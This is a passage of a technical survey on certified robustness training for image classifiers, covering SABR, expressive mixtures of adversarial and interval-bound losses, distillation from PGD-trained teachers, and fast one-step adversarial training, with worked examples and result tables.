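Certified accuracy fell by more than half when the box was placed without an attack. Letting the box extend outside the ball did no harm, even though the loss then covered inputs that the verifier would never check.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR training left far fewer ReLUs unstable than PGD training did, without making nearly as many inactive as IBP training did. Over the whole ball, 3.67% of the SABR network's ReLUs were unstable under interval bounds, compared with 65.5% after PGD training and 1.18% after IBP training. On an average image, 35.9% of its ReLUs were active, compared with 36.5% after PGD training and 26.2% after IBP training.

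SABR's results also depend on a precise verifier. As λ decreased from 1, the share of images that IBP could certify fell quickly, while the share that branch and bound could certify rose and then fell. To check whether the verifier explained SABR's lead, Müller and colleagues ran the same branch-and-bound tool on older networks. At 2/255, it raised a CROWN-IBP network's certified accuracy from 54.0% to 58.2%. That network's accuracy under attack was only 59.6%, so no verifier could have raised its certified accuracy to SABR's 62.6%. At 8/255, however, an IBP network matched SABR's certified accuracy of 35.3%, and SABR's standard accuracy was three points higher.

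For the 2/255 network, they also multiplied the outputs of unstable ReLUs by 0.8 when computing the bounds. Kaulen and colleagues explain that this shifts the emphasis further towards the adversarial loss.

### Expressive losses

SABR with λ = 0 is adversarial training, and with λ = 1 it is IBP training. De Palma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that this range, and not the small box itself, is what makes the method work. They call a family of losses L_α expressive if

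- L_0 = L_adv and L_1 = L_ver,
- L_α always lies between L_adv and L_ver, and
- L_α rises continuously as α goes from 0 to 1.

SABR meets this definition with α = λ. Three simpler losses were built to test whether the details of a loss matter. Each runs an attack over the whole ball to get the margins z_k(x_adv), runs IBP over the same ball to get the lower bounds m_k, and combines the two.

CC-IBP, where CC stands for convex combination, mixes the margins before applying cross-entropy:

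L_CC = ln(1 + Σ e^(−[(1 − α) · z_k(x_adv) + α · m_k])).

MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, mixes the losses:

L_MTL = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_ver.

Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which puts α in the exponents:

L_Exp = L_adv^(1 − α) · L_ver^α.

On the tiny network with α = 0.5, the attack gives a margin of 0.2 and IBP a limit of −0.2:

| Loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
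| Adversarial | margin 0.2 | 0.598 |
| Exp-IBP | √(0.598 × 0.798) | 0.691 |
| CC-IBP | margin (0.2 − 0.2)/2 = 0 | 0.693 |
| SABR, half-size box | margin 0 | 0.693 |
| MTL-IBP | (0.598 + 0.798)/2 | 0.698 |
| Verified | margin −0.2 | 0.798 |

For the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is at least as large as each of the other two mixtures. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins, so the loss at an average of two sets of margins cannot exceed the average of the two losses, which gives L_CC ≤ L_MTL. The inequality L_Exp ≤ L_MTL holds because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights.

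With only one rival class, Exp-IBP is also never higher than CC-IBP, but with several rivals the order can reverse. Suppose there are two rivals, with margins of 5 and 10 under attack and IBP lower bounds of 5 and 3. At α = 0.5, the loss is 0.008 for CC-IBP, 0.019 for Exp-IBP and 0.031 for MTL-IBP. CC-IBP is lowest because the second rival's large margin under attack offsets much of the effect of its low bound. In MTL-IBP, the low bound adds the same amount to the loss however well the network resists the attack.

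Two methods with the same loss can also train a network differently. Suppose the tiny network has a weight w in front of its second ReLU. Lowering w by 0.1 raises the margin under attack by 0.02 and the IBP limit by 0.06. CC-IBP and SABR both start from a loss of 0.693, but the same change raises the CC-IBP margin by 0.04 and the SABR margin by 0.05.

### Results by dataset and radius

De Palma and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network in every setting, using the initialisation and warm-up regularisers of Shi and colleagues and an ℓ1 penalty. They verified the results with branch and bound, allowing up to 30 minutes per image. The last column gives a strong earlier result for comparison. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy:

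| Dataset and ε | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.30% / 98.43% | 99.25% / 98.38% | – | TAPS: 99.19% / 98.39% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.81% / 93.58% | 98.80% / 93.62% | – | Wider SABR: 98.48% / 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.09% / 63.78% | 80.11% / 63.24% | 80.61% / 61.65% | Wider SABR: 79.89% / 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.71% / 35.27% | 53.35% / 35.44% | 53.97% / 35.04% | SortNet: 54.84% / 40.39% |
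| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 38.61% / 26.39% | 37.56% / 26.09% | 38.71% / 26.18% | STAPS: 28.98% / 22.16% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 19.62% / 11.87% | 20.15% / 12.13% | 22.73% / 13.30% | SortNet: 14.79% / 9.54% |

The simple mixtures matched or slightly beat more complicated methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and clearly beat them on the two larger datasets. SortNet's certified accuracy was five points higher on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but it did worse than the mixtures in every other setting. SortNet is a specialised architecture that limits how quickly its outputs can change, so its robustness comes partly from its design.

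Small differences in the table mean little, because certified accuracy varied between 34.73% and 35.34% in repeated runs of CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The researchers also tuned on the evaluation images, as with IBP-R. On ImageNet64, verification was so slow that they ran it only for α of at least 0.05, which favoured Exp-IBP because its loss tends to be lower at the same α.

The large gain on TinyImageNet comes more from tuning than from the new formulas. When the team retuned SABR with λ = 0.01 instead of 0.4 and a stronger ℓ1 penalty, SABR reached 38.68% standard and 25.85% certified accuracy, almost the same as the three mixtures.

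This supports the claim that the exact formula matters little as long as the loss is expressive. It is weaker evidence that expressiveness is necessary, because the team took the results for most non-expressive methods from earlier papers instead of retuning those methods as carefully. STAPS, a more complicated combination, was already close on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 62.98% certified accuracy.

At α = 0.5, the MTL-IBP loss is half the equal-weight sum that Fan and Li used as a baseline for AdvIBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 26.22% of images for that baseline, 33.43% for AdvIBP and about 34.6% for MTL-IBP. The formula therefore doesn't explain the baseline's lower result. De Palma and colleagues point to its older training procedure, which froze one layer at a time, as COLT does, and lacked the newer initialisation and regularisers. MTL-IBP took under five hours to train on one GPU,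 while AdvIBP took about six days on four older ones.

Even the best mixtures substantially reduce standard accuracy. Compared with the PGD-trained networks that De Palma later reported, CC-IBP loses about eight points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and more than 24 at 8/255.

### The attack is usually a single step

In most of their experiments, Melis and colleagues used a single FGSM step from a random start as the attack, with a step size so large that the attacked input always landed on the boundary of the ball. They used PGD only for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with eight steps. They nevertheless write the adversarial part of MTL-IBP as a PGD loss, and papers often describe these methods as mixing PGD with IBP.

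In that one setting, the attack also covered a ball of radius 4.2/255, while the interval bounds covered only 2/255. The adversarial loss can then exceed the verified loss, so the definition of an expressive loss no longer strictly applies. Enlarging the attack radius on the tiny network in the same proportion, to 0.42, lowers the margin the attack finds to −0.24. The adversarial loss is then 0.820, above the verified loss of 0.798.

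De Palma and colleagues tested how much the attack contributes by training CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 with PGD, with one step, and with no attack at all:

| Attack in training | Standard / certified, 2/255 | Standard / certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-step PGD | 80.09% / 63.78% | 53.12% / 35.17% |
| One step | 80.22% / 62.94% | 53.71% / 35.27% |
| None | 82.12% / 38.80% | 57.95% / 33.21% |

Compared with a single-step attack, PGD added less than one point of certified accuracy at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but raised training time by more than 60%. Removing the attack lowered certified accuracy by about 25 points at 2/255 but by only two points at 8/255, because the verified loss already had a large weight there. The team used a higher α when there was no attack, to keep the networks verifiable, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the attack's effect.

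One-step training on its own can collapse, as it did for Mądry and colleagues, but none of these networks collapsed. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the interval bounds prevent collapse by regularising the network.

### What α changes

Standard accuracy falls steadily as α rises. Certified accuracy under branch and bound can rise and then fall, because a higher α makes the network easier to verify but eventually leaves it too inaccurate. The best α depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all three mixtures did best with α around 0.5. At 2/255, the chosen values were 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP.

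The formulas explain this order. Suppose there is one rival class, with a margin of 3 under attack and a very loose IBP limit of −20:

| α | Exp-IBP | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.248 |
| 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.403 | 2.044 |

With α = 0.01, the verified loss already dominates MTL-IBP but barely affects Exp-IBP. MTL-IBP therefore needs a smaller α than Exp-IBP when the bounds are loose. Exp-IBP was also the hardest to tune at 2/255, where only a narrow range of α around 0.1 worked well.

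The value of α also determines which verifier can certify the network. These are the certified accuracies of some of the CC-IBP networks under three verifiers:

| Dataset and ε | α | IBP alone | IBP or CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.1 | 94.30% | 96.37% | 98.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |
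| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.05% | 23.58% | 26.39% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 0.92% | 10.64% | 11.87% |

With α = 0.5, IBP alone certifies almost as many images as branch and bound, but with α = 0.01 it certifies practically none, even though its bounds were part of the training loss. At that setting the verified loss acts purely as a regulariser. It changes the network enough for tighter verifiers to certify images, but never becomes small enough for IBP to prove anything.

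A larger radius requires a larger α because branch and bound is less effective there, so training has to do more to make the network easy to verify.

### Why a closer estimate can train a worse network

SABR and TAPS were both designed to estimate the worst-case loss more accurately. Müller and colleagues compared SABR's bounds with exact values on 100 MNIST images and found them closer on average than the bounds from IBP or a strong PGD attack. If the accuracy of the estimate were what mattered, the best α would be the one that brings the training loss closest to L*.

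De Palma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They held back a fifth of the training images and trained networks with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, using five values of α at each radius. L* was too hard to compute, so they instead used the loss from branch-and-bound limits, running the verifier for 15 seconds per margin on 100 of the held-back images.

They then selected α in two ways. One choice minimised the sum of the standard and branch-and-bound losses, and the other brought the training loss closest on average to the branch-and-bound loss. After retraining on all the training images, they measured standard and certified accuracy on the test set:

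| ε | Loss | α with the lowest summed loss | α with the closest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01: 79.95% / 63.70% | 0.003: 81.93% / 61.12% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.007: 79.26% / 63.33% | 0.003: 79.86% / 62.43% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.01: 79.69% / 63.33% | 0.003: 81.48% / 60.01% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5: 53.62% / 35.11% | 0.7: 51.45% / 35.29% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.3: 57.15% / 33.84% | 0.3: 57.15% / 33.84% |
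| 8/255 | SABR | 0.4: 57.23% / 33.47% | 0.7: 51.95% / 35.01% |

At 2/255, the closest estimate of the branch-and-bound loss gave lower certified accuracy for all three losses, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. The better networks came from losses that overestimated the branch-and-bound loss, and therefore also L*, since the branch-and-bound loss is an upper bound on L*.

The evidence at 8/255 is less clear. Training with the closest estimate raised certified accuracy by 0.2 points for CC-IBP and 1.5 points for SABR, and lowered standard accuracy by 2.2 and 5.3 points. De Palma and colleagues count this as a worse trade-off because they add the two accuracies together, but someone who cared mainly about certified accuracy could prefer it. The test also used only 100 images to measure the estimates and, apart from the retraining, one run per setting. The results refute the idea that the closest estimate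 always produces the best network, but they don't show that the estimate's accuracy is irrelevant.

The result is less surprising given the tiny network, where the attack finds the true worst input and α = 0 therefore gives L* exactly. But α = 0 is plain adversarial training, which does not train the network to be easier to verify. A loss that overestimates L* can be more useful, because part of the overestimate comes from the looseness that later makes proofs fail. The TAPS loss had the same problem when used without the IBP loss.

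### Variations on the mixture

*Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2024) describes a later method that still combines attacks and bounds, but computes a robustness radius for each image and trains on the robust loss at that radius instead of using the same ε for all. On the tiny network, IBP's limit at radius r is 0.6 − 4r, so IBP can prove robustness up to r = 0.15. Training at a radius near that value would avoid requiring a bound that IBP cannot yet give. Nurlanov et al. report better standard accuracy for networks that remain verifiable.

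Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, want a network to stay verifiable after compression. Their method, CACTUS, averages a loss over the full network and several compressed copies:

L = average over copies of [ κ · L(x, y) + (1 − κ) · L_SABR ].

For pruning, which removes weights, CACTUS reselects the pruned copies for every batch, and the gradients from each copy update the weights it shares with the full network. Quantisation, which rounds weights to a coarse grid, has no useful gradient. Since rounding moves each weight by at most half a grid step, CACTUS instead searches a small box around the weights for the most damaging change, in addition to attacking the image.

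SABR's small box also works outside classification. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applies it to variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a random code and reconstruct it. In a preliminary CIFAR-10 test with an attack radius of 8/255, a box with a tenth of that radius lowered the baseline error from 0.0062 to 0.0054, but lowered the certified error only from 0.0153 to 0.0151.

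AD-CERT (Melis et al., 2026) keeps the IBP loss in the mixture but replaces L_adv with adversarial distillation, so the network learns from a teacher's scores.

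## Using PGD-trained networks as teachers

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The student learns from the teacher's class probabilities as well as the true labels. These probabilities carry extra information, for example that a picture of a cat looks a little like a dog.

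Researchers had already used distillation for provable robustness. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) trains a student to match a provably robust teacher's outputs on noisy images. The teacher is trained for randomised smoothing, which derives probabilistic guarantees from a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. De Palma instead uses a PGD-trained teacher, which verifiers can hardly certify. The method is called CC-Dist because it adds distillation to CC-IBP.

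### Matching the teacher's features

CC-Dist works with features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer. The teacher's features on the unaltered image serve as targets t_i. Ideally the student's features a_i would stay close to them everywhere in the perturbation ball, so the quantity to minimise is

R* = max over x' of Σ (a_i(x') − t_i)².

Like the worst-case loss, R* is too hard to compute during training. An attack gives a lower bound on it, and IBP gives an upper bound. If IBP shows that feature i lies between l_i and u_i, its squared distance from the target t_i is at most the larger of (l_i − t_i)² and (u_i − t_i)². Summing these maxima over all features gives the upper bound on R*.

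CC-Dist moves between the two estimates using the same α as CC-IBP. It first pulls both limits towards the feature's value at the attacked input:

low_i = (1 − α) · a_i(x_adv) + α · l_i and high_i = (1 − α) · a_i(x_adv) + α · u_i.

The complete loss, apart from the usual ℓ1 penalty, is

L = L_CC + β · Σ max( (low_i − t_i)², (high_i − t_i)² ).

L_CC is the CC-IBP loss, which trains the student to classify correctly and keeps it verifiable. The second term pulls the student's features towards the teacher's but lets the last layer differ. De Palma sets β to 5 divided by the number of features, so this term is five times the average squared distance per feature.

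In the tiny network, the features are the two ReLU outputs. Suppose the teacher's features for the input (0.6, 0.4) are 1.0 and 0, and the attack on the student ends at (0.4, 0.2):

| | First feature | Second feature | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (α = 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 |
| Mixture (α = 0.5) | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| IBP (α = 1) | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 |

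The true maximum is 0.36, at (0.8, 0.2). The attack misses this point because it searches for a low margin rather than a large feature distance. CC-Dist reuses the attacked input that CC-IBP already requires.

Using one α for both terms also makes them consistent. Taking the lowest first feature and the highest second feature from the mixture gives a margin of 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0, which equals the mixed margin in the CC-IBP loss. De Palma proves that the two margins match for any network whose last layer is affine, as it normally is. With β = 2.5 for two features, the total loss is 0.693 + 2.5 × 0.32 = 1.493.

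### Gains over CC-IBP

De Palma trained a seven-layer convolutional network with and without distillation, six times each, and gave the teacher the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, average standard accuracy rose from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. These are the average gains in the three settings where both accuracies improved:

| Dataset and ε | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
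|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | +1.76 points | +0.92 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | +2.55 points | +1.16 points |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | +2.21 points | +0.56 points |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only standard accuracy clearly improved. SortNet still has the highest certified accuracy there.

The gains are modest, but earlier gains were too. De Palma calculates that SABR improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by 0.87 points over previous methods, and CC-IBP by 0.50.

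Distillation explains only part of the improvement over published results. On ImageNet64, the first CC-Dist network reached 28.17% standard and 13.96% certified accuracy, compared with the 19.62% and 11.87% reported for CC-IBP in 2023. But CC-IBP reached 25.94% and 13.69% in De Palma's experiments, mainly because α was ten times smaller. The comparison may also slightly favour CC-Dist, because De Palma chose each teacher by how well its student did on the evaluation images, and CC-IBP had no such choice to tune.

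Training, including the time to train the teacher, took about 17% longer than CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, 40% longer on ImageNet64 and 70% longer on TinyImageNet. Verification took an estimated 55% to 75% longer.

De Palma reports that SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R also benefit from this idea. MTL-IBP uses the same distillation term as CC-Dist. For SABR, the feature bounds are computed over the small box around the attacked input. IBP-R has no verified loss, so its version uses only the distance at the attacked input.

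### How close the students come

The next table compares the first CC-IBP and CC-Dist networks with the teachers. All figures are for the full test sets:

| Dataset and ε | Standard: CC-IBP | Standard: CC-Dist | Standard: teacher | AutoAttack: CC-Dist | AutoAttack: teacher | Certified: CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.51% | 81.55% | 88.23% | 70.71% | 73.26% | 64.60% |
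| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.46% | 55.13% | 78.16% | 36.80% | 41.62% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.28% | 43.78% | 47.18% | 32.30% | 34.17% | 27.88% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.94% | 28.17% | 40.30% | 17.87% | 25.34% | 13.96% |

On TinyImageNet, distillation closed about 42% of the gap in standard accuracy between CC-IBP and the teacher. It closed 23% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 16% on ImageNet64, and only 3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. De Palma attributes the weak result at 8/255 to the larger difference between teacher and student. With α = 0.5, the verified loss changes the student too much for it to match the teacher closely.

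A more accurate and robust teacher does not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried a residual network as the teacher. It had higher standard accuracy than the usual teacher (50.90% against 47.18%) and was more robust to PGD, but its student had lower standard accuracy (43.03% against 44.08%) and lower certified accuracy (26.09% against 27.40%). The residual teacher had trained for only 30 epochs, compared with 100 for the usual one, so longer training might change this result.

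### Teachers trained without attacks

Any teacher might help, simply because its features are a useful extra training signal. To test this, De Palma replaced the PGD-trained teacher with an ordinarily trained one on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Teacher | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| Ordinarily trained | 81.48% | 62.52% |
| None (CC-IBP) | 79.51% | 63.50% |

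Both teachers raised standard accuracy by about two points, but only the PGD-trained one raised certified accuracy. This is good evidence that the teacher's robustness matters, although each row reports a single run and the ordinary teacher's student was trained with a smaller β.

The worst-case distance seems less important. Measuring the distance only on the unaltered image gave 81.52% standard and 64.50% certified accuracy, almost the same as the full method. At 8/255, again in single runs, none of the simpler versions clearly beat the full method or fell far behind it.

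The choice of layer mattered more. Matching the features one layer earlier lowered certified accuracy at 2/255 to 63.11%, below CC-IBP. Matching the mixed margins to the teacher's margins instead of matching features gave 80.61% standard and 63.65% certified accuracy. De Palma suggests that features contain more information than scores, and that the student may benefit from learning its own last layer.

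### AD-CERT: a teacher in place of the labels

Melis and colleagues match outputs instead of features. Their AD-CERT loss is

L = (1 − α) · KL( p_t(x) ‖ p_s(x_adv) ) + α · L_ver,

where p_t(x) contains the teacher's class probabilities on the unaltered image and p_s(x_adv) the student's on the attacked one. The teacher enters through the first term, the distillation term, and the true label only through the verified loss, whereas CC-Dist keeps the whole CC-IBP loss and adds the teacher's features to it.

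The distillation term gives the same weight updates as adversarial training that uses the teacher's probabilities as labels. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas with the teacher's probabilities it is lowest when the student's margins under attack equal the teacher's margins on the unaltered image.

Suppose the tiny network's teacher has a margin of 0.8, which gives the correct class a probability of 69%. Under attack, the student has a margin of 0.2, or a probability of 55%. The slope of the distillation loss with respect to the student's margin is the student's probability minus the teacher's, or −0.14, compared with −0.45 for an ordinary label. The distillation term is 0.041, and with α = 0.5 the total loss is 0.420.

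AD-CERT is therefore not an expressive loss in the strict sense. At α = 0 it equals 0.041 here, while the adversarial loss is 0.598.

The distillation term needs attacked images if the rest of the loss does not include an attack. Melis and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 students at 2/255 without any verified loss, using a teacher with 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. The student's AutoAttack accuracy was 30.72% when it was trained to match the teacher on unaltered images and 73.62% when it was trained to match on attacked images. De Palma's version that compared features only on unaltered images avoided this problem because its CC-IBP loss still included an attack.

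With tuned settings, AD-CERT reached 79.21% standard accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The corresponding figures were 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255, and 40.06% and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. AD-CERT's certified accuracy was on average 0.37 points higher than De Palma reported for CC-Dist, but its standard accuracy was 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. On MNIST, it beat the best earlier certified results by 0.01 and 0.03 points, or one and three images out of 10,000.

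### Where the two papers disagree

Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-Dist in their own software, with the same teacher, training procedure and verifier as AD-CERT. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| Dataset and ε | CC-Dist as first reported | CC-Dist retrained | AD-CERT in the same setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.55% / 64.60% | 81.04% / 59.80% | 79.21% / 65.20% |
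| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.13% / 35.52% | 54.32% / 34.55% | 53.49% / 35.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.78% / 27.88% | 43.79% / 23.57% | 41.38% / 27.68% |

Both papers report higher standard accuracy for CC-Dist, but the certified accuracies they report for it differ by more than four points in two settings. The retrained networks were mostly just harder to verify, since their accuracy under AutoAttack was close to that of De Palma's networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (69.97% against 70.71%) and slightly higher on TinyImageNet.

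Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings and acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. Since α and the ℓ1 weight matched De Palma's, they see the teacher as the main remaining difference. But when they tried four teachers at 8/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged only from 33.75% to 34.81%. The teacher might matter more at 2/255, but the two teams also used different verifiers and handled batch normalisation differently. The retrained figures therefore don't show that matching features is inherently worse for certification.

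The evidence for AD-CERT is stronger at 8/255, where Melis and colleagues repeated training three times. Certified accuracy averaged 35.78% for AD-CERT, 35.05% for MTL-IBP and 34.68% for CC-Dist. AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist is large compared with the variation between runs, but its lead over MTL-IBP is smaller than MTL-IBP's standard deviation of 0.90 points.

The papers tested different losses, which may explain why they also seem to disagree about whether features or outputs make better targets. De Palma's output-matching loss included IBP bounds in the comparison with the teacher and kept the CC-IBP loss alongside it, while AD-CERT compares only the attacked outputs.

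At 8/255, replacing the robust teacher with an ordinarily trained one lowered AD-CERT's certified accuracy from 35.85% to 35.37%, a smaller drop than CC-Dist had at 2/255. The result was still above the 34.80% that Melis and colleagues obtained with CC-IBP. A robust teacher was better in both papers, but only De Palma's experiment suggests that distillation needs a robust teacher to improve certified accuracy.

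### How an unprovable teacher can help

A PGD-trained teacher gives the student target values for individual images, but not its weights, unstable neurons or loose bounds. The student can approach the same values with weights that are easier to verify, just as a network that outputs the constant 4 is easier to bound than one that computes 4 as (2 + x) + (2 − x). The success of CC-Dist suggests that the features PGD training finds are useful for provable robustness, and that much of the difficulty of verifying the teacher comes from how it computes them.

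This separation is incomplete, since the students still lose accuracy. If easily verified weights could reproduce the teacher's features everywhere in the ball, the student could match the teacher's accuracy, but it falls 23 points short on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The seven-layer network may be unable to compute such features verifiably, or training may fail to find the right weights.

Some of the benefit may also come from distillation itself. De Palma notes that a student network can outperform its teacher even if both have the same architecture and training goal. A teacher trained with CC-IBP would be a useful further control, because any gain from it could not come from PGD training's higher accuracy.

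## Using bound penalties to improve resistance to attacks

A penalty on loose bounds can also make a network more resistant to attacks, whether or not anyone can prove its robustness. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) applied such penalties mainly to one-step adversarial training. One-step training takes much less computation than PGD training, but the network can suddenly lose almost all its robustness.

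### What one-step training saves

A training step with a K-step attack computes K gradients for the attack and one for the weights, so seven-step PGD needs eight gradient computations and FGSM needs two. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured nearly this four-to-one ratio in *Fast is better than free*. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 105 seconds with PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM.

FGSM training had a poor reputation because the resulting networks had no resistance to PGD. Wong and colleagues found that starting the step from a random point in the perturbation ball could fix this. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

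| Attack in training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original input | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

They say the random-start version is as effective as PGD training, but in this table it is more than four points behind. On MNIST the two were practically equal. At ε = 0.1, a complete verifier proved 96.8% of images robust for a small FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for a PGD-trained one.

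### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues called the failure in the first and fourth rows catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked it during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The training loop measures only the loss under FGSM, so the network appears to be improving.

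FGSM finds the worst input in the ball if the loss is linear there. Training can lower the FGSM loss by making the network robust, but also by curving the loss surface so that the step ends where the loss is low. Suppose the margin is 0.6 at the original image, −0.3 halfway along the step and 0.9 at the end. The halfway point is an adversarial example, but training doesn't use it because FGSM returns only the endpoint.

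Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM fails because it only produces examples at the corners of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD example to a corner before training on it. Accuracy under PGD attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so corner examples are good enough for training if the attack finds the right corners.

They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. With step size η, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

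√(ε²/3 + η²/2 − η³/(6ε)).

For ε = 8/255 and η = 10/255 this is about 7/255. An FGSM step of 7/255 with no randomness did almost as well as the random start, at 45.35% against 45.60%, when training stopped before any collapse.

A random start also only postpones the problem. With the recommended step size, it raised the largest radius at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. Longer training can bring the collapse back. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th.

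### Stronger noise and straighter losses

N-FGSM, which Pau de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses more noise. It usually draws the starting point from a ball of radius 2ε, takes a step of size ε, and does not clip the result back to the ball of radius ε. It takes no more compute than a random start and works at larger radii, but it can still collapse at the largest ones.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises curvature directly. It compares the loss gradient at the original input with the gradient at a random point in the ball, and trains the network to bring their average cosine close to 1. On the tiny network, the two gradients point the same way if the random point has x1 greater than x2, which is true in seven eighths of the ball. In the remaining eighth the cosine is 0.707, so the average is 0.963.

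GradAlign has to differentiate the gradients themselves, which is slow. ELLE, which Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs only loss values. It picks two random points a and b in the ball and a random t between 0 and 1, and penalises the square of

L(t·a + (1 − t)·b) − t·L(a) − (1 − t)·L(b).

This is zero if the loss is linear. On the tiny network with a = (0.4, 0.6), b = (0.6, 0.2) and t = ½, the loss is 0.437 at the midpoint and averages 0.485 over the two endpoints.

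### From curvature to interval bounds

A network that is closer to linear within the ball also tends to have tighter bounds. De Palma and colleagues therefore compared the interval bound propagation (IBP) losses of networks trained with different attacks, none of which had any penalty on the bounds. These are the results for a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Attack in training | IBP loss at 8/255 | IBP loss at 24/255 |
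|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1,910,000 | 3,310,000 |
| Five-step PGD | 1,720,000 | 213,000 |
| Ten-step PGD | 979,000 | 26,000 |

More attack steps gave smaller IBP losses, especially at the larger radius, where N-FGSM had collapsed. This is only a correlation, so the team then tested whether reducing the IBP loss directly would improve resistance to attacks.

They used Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the adversarial and IBP losses, and chose α to maximise accuracy under attack. How the two losses are combined matters in deep networks. Before training, an 18-layer residual network had an average IBP loss of 2.2 × 10^16 at a perturbation radius of 24/255. With α = 0.02, the IBP loss multiplies the Exp-IBP loss by about 2. MTL-IBP adds the two losses, so its IBP term would be 220 million even with α = 10^−8. Training with MTL-IBP therefore has to raise both α and the radius of the bounds gradually.

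### ForwAbs

De Palma and colleagues also introduced a cheaper penalty, ForwAbs. Of the two forward passes that IBP needs, it keeps only the one that computes interval widths from the absolute weights |W|:

L = L_adv + λ · Σ D_n, where D_1 = 2ε |W_1| 1 and D_k = |W_k| D_(k−1).

Here 1 is a vector of ones, n is the number of layers, and the sum runs over the outputs. Each D_k is an upper bound on the widths of the IBP intervals at layer k. D_k ignores the ReLUs, which can only narrow an interval, so it can be computed without the midpoints.

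On the tiny network, D_1 is 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8 for both hidden neurons. The margin weights these neurons by 1 and −1, so the penalty is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. This is slightly more than IBP's width of 1.4, because ForwAbs ignores the second neuron's ReLU, which cuts that neuron's interval from 0.8 to 0.6. With λ = 0.1 and the PGD example, the total loss is 0.598 + 0.16 = 0.758.

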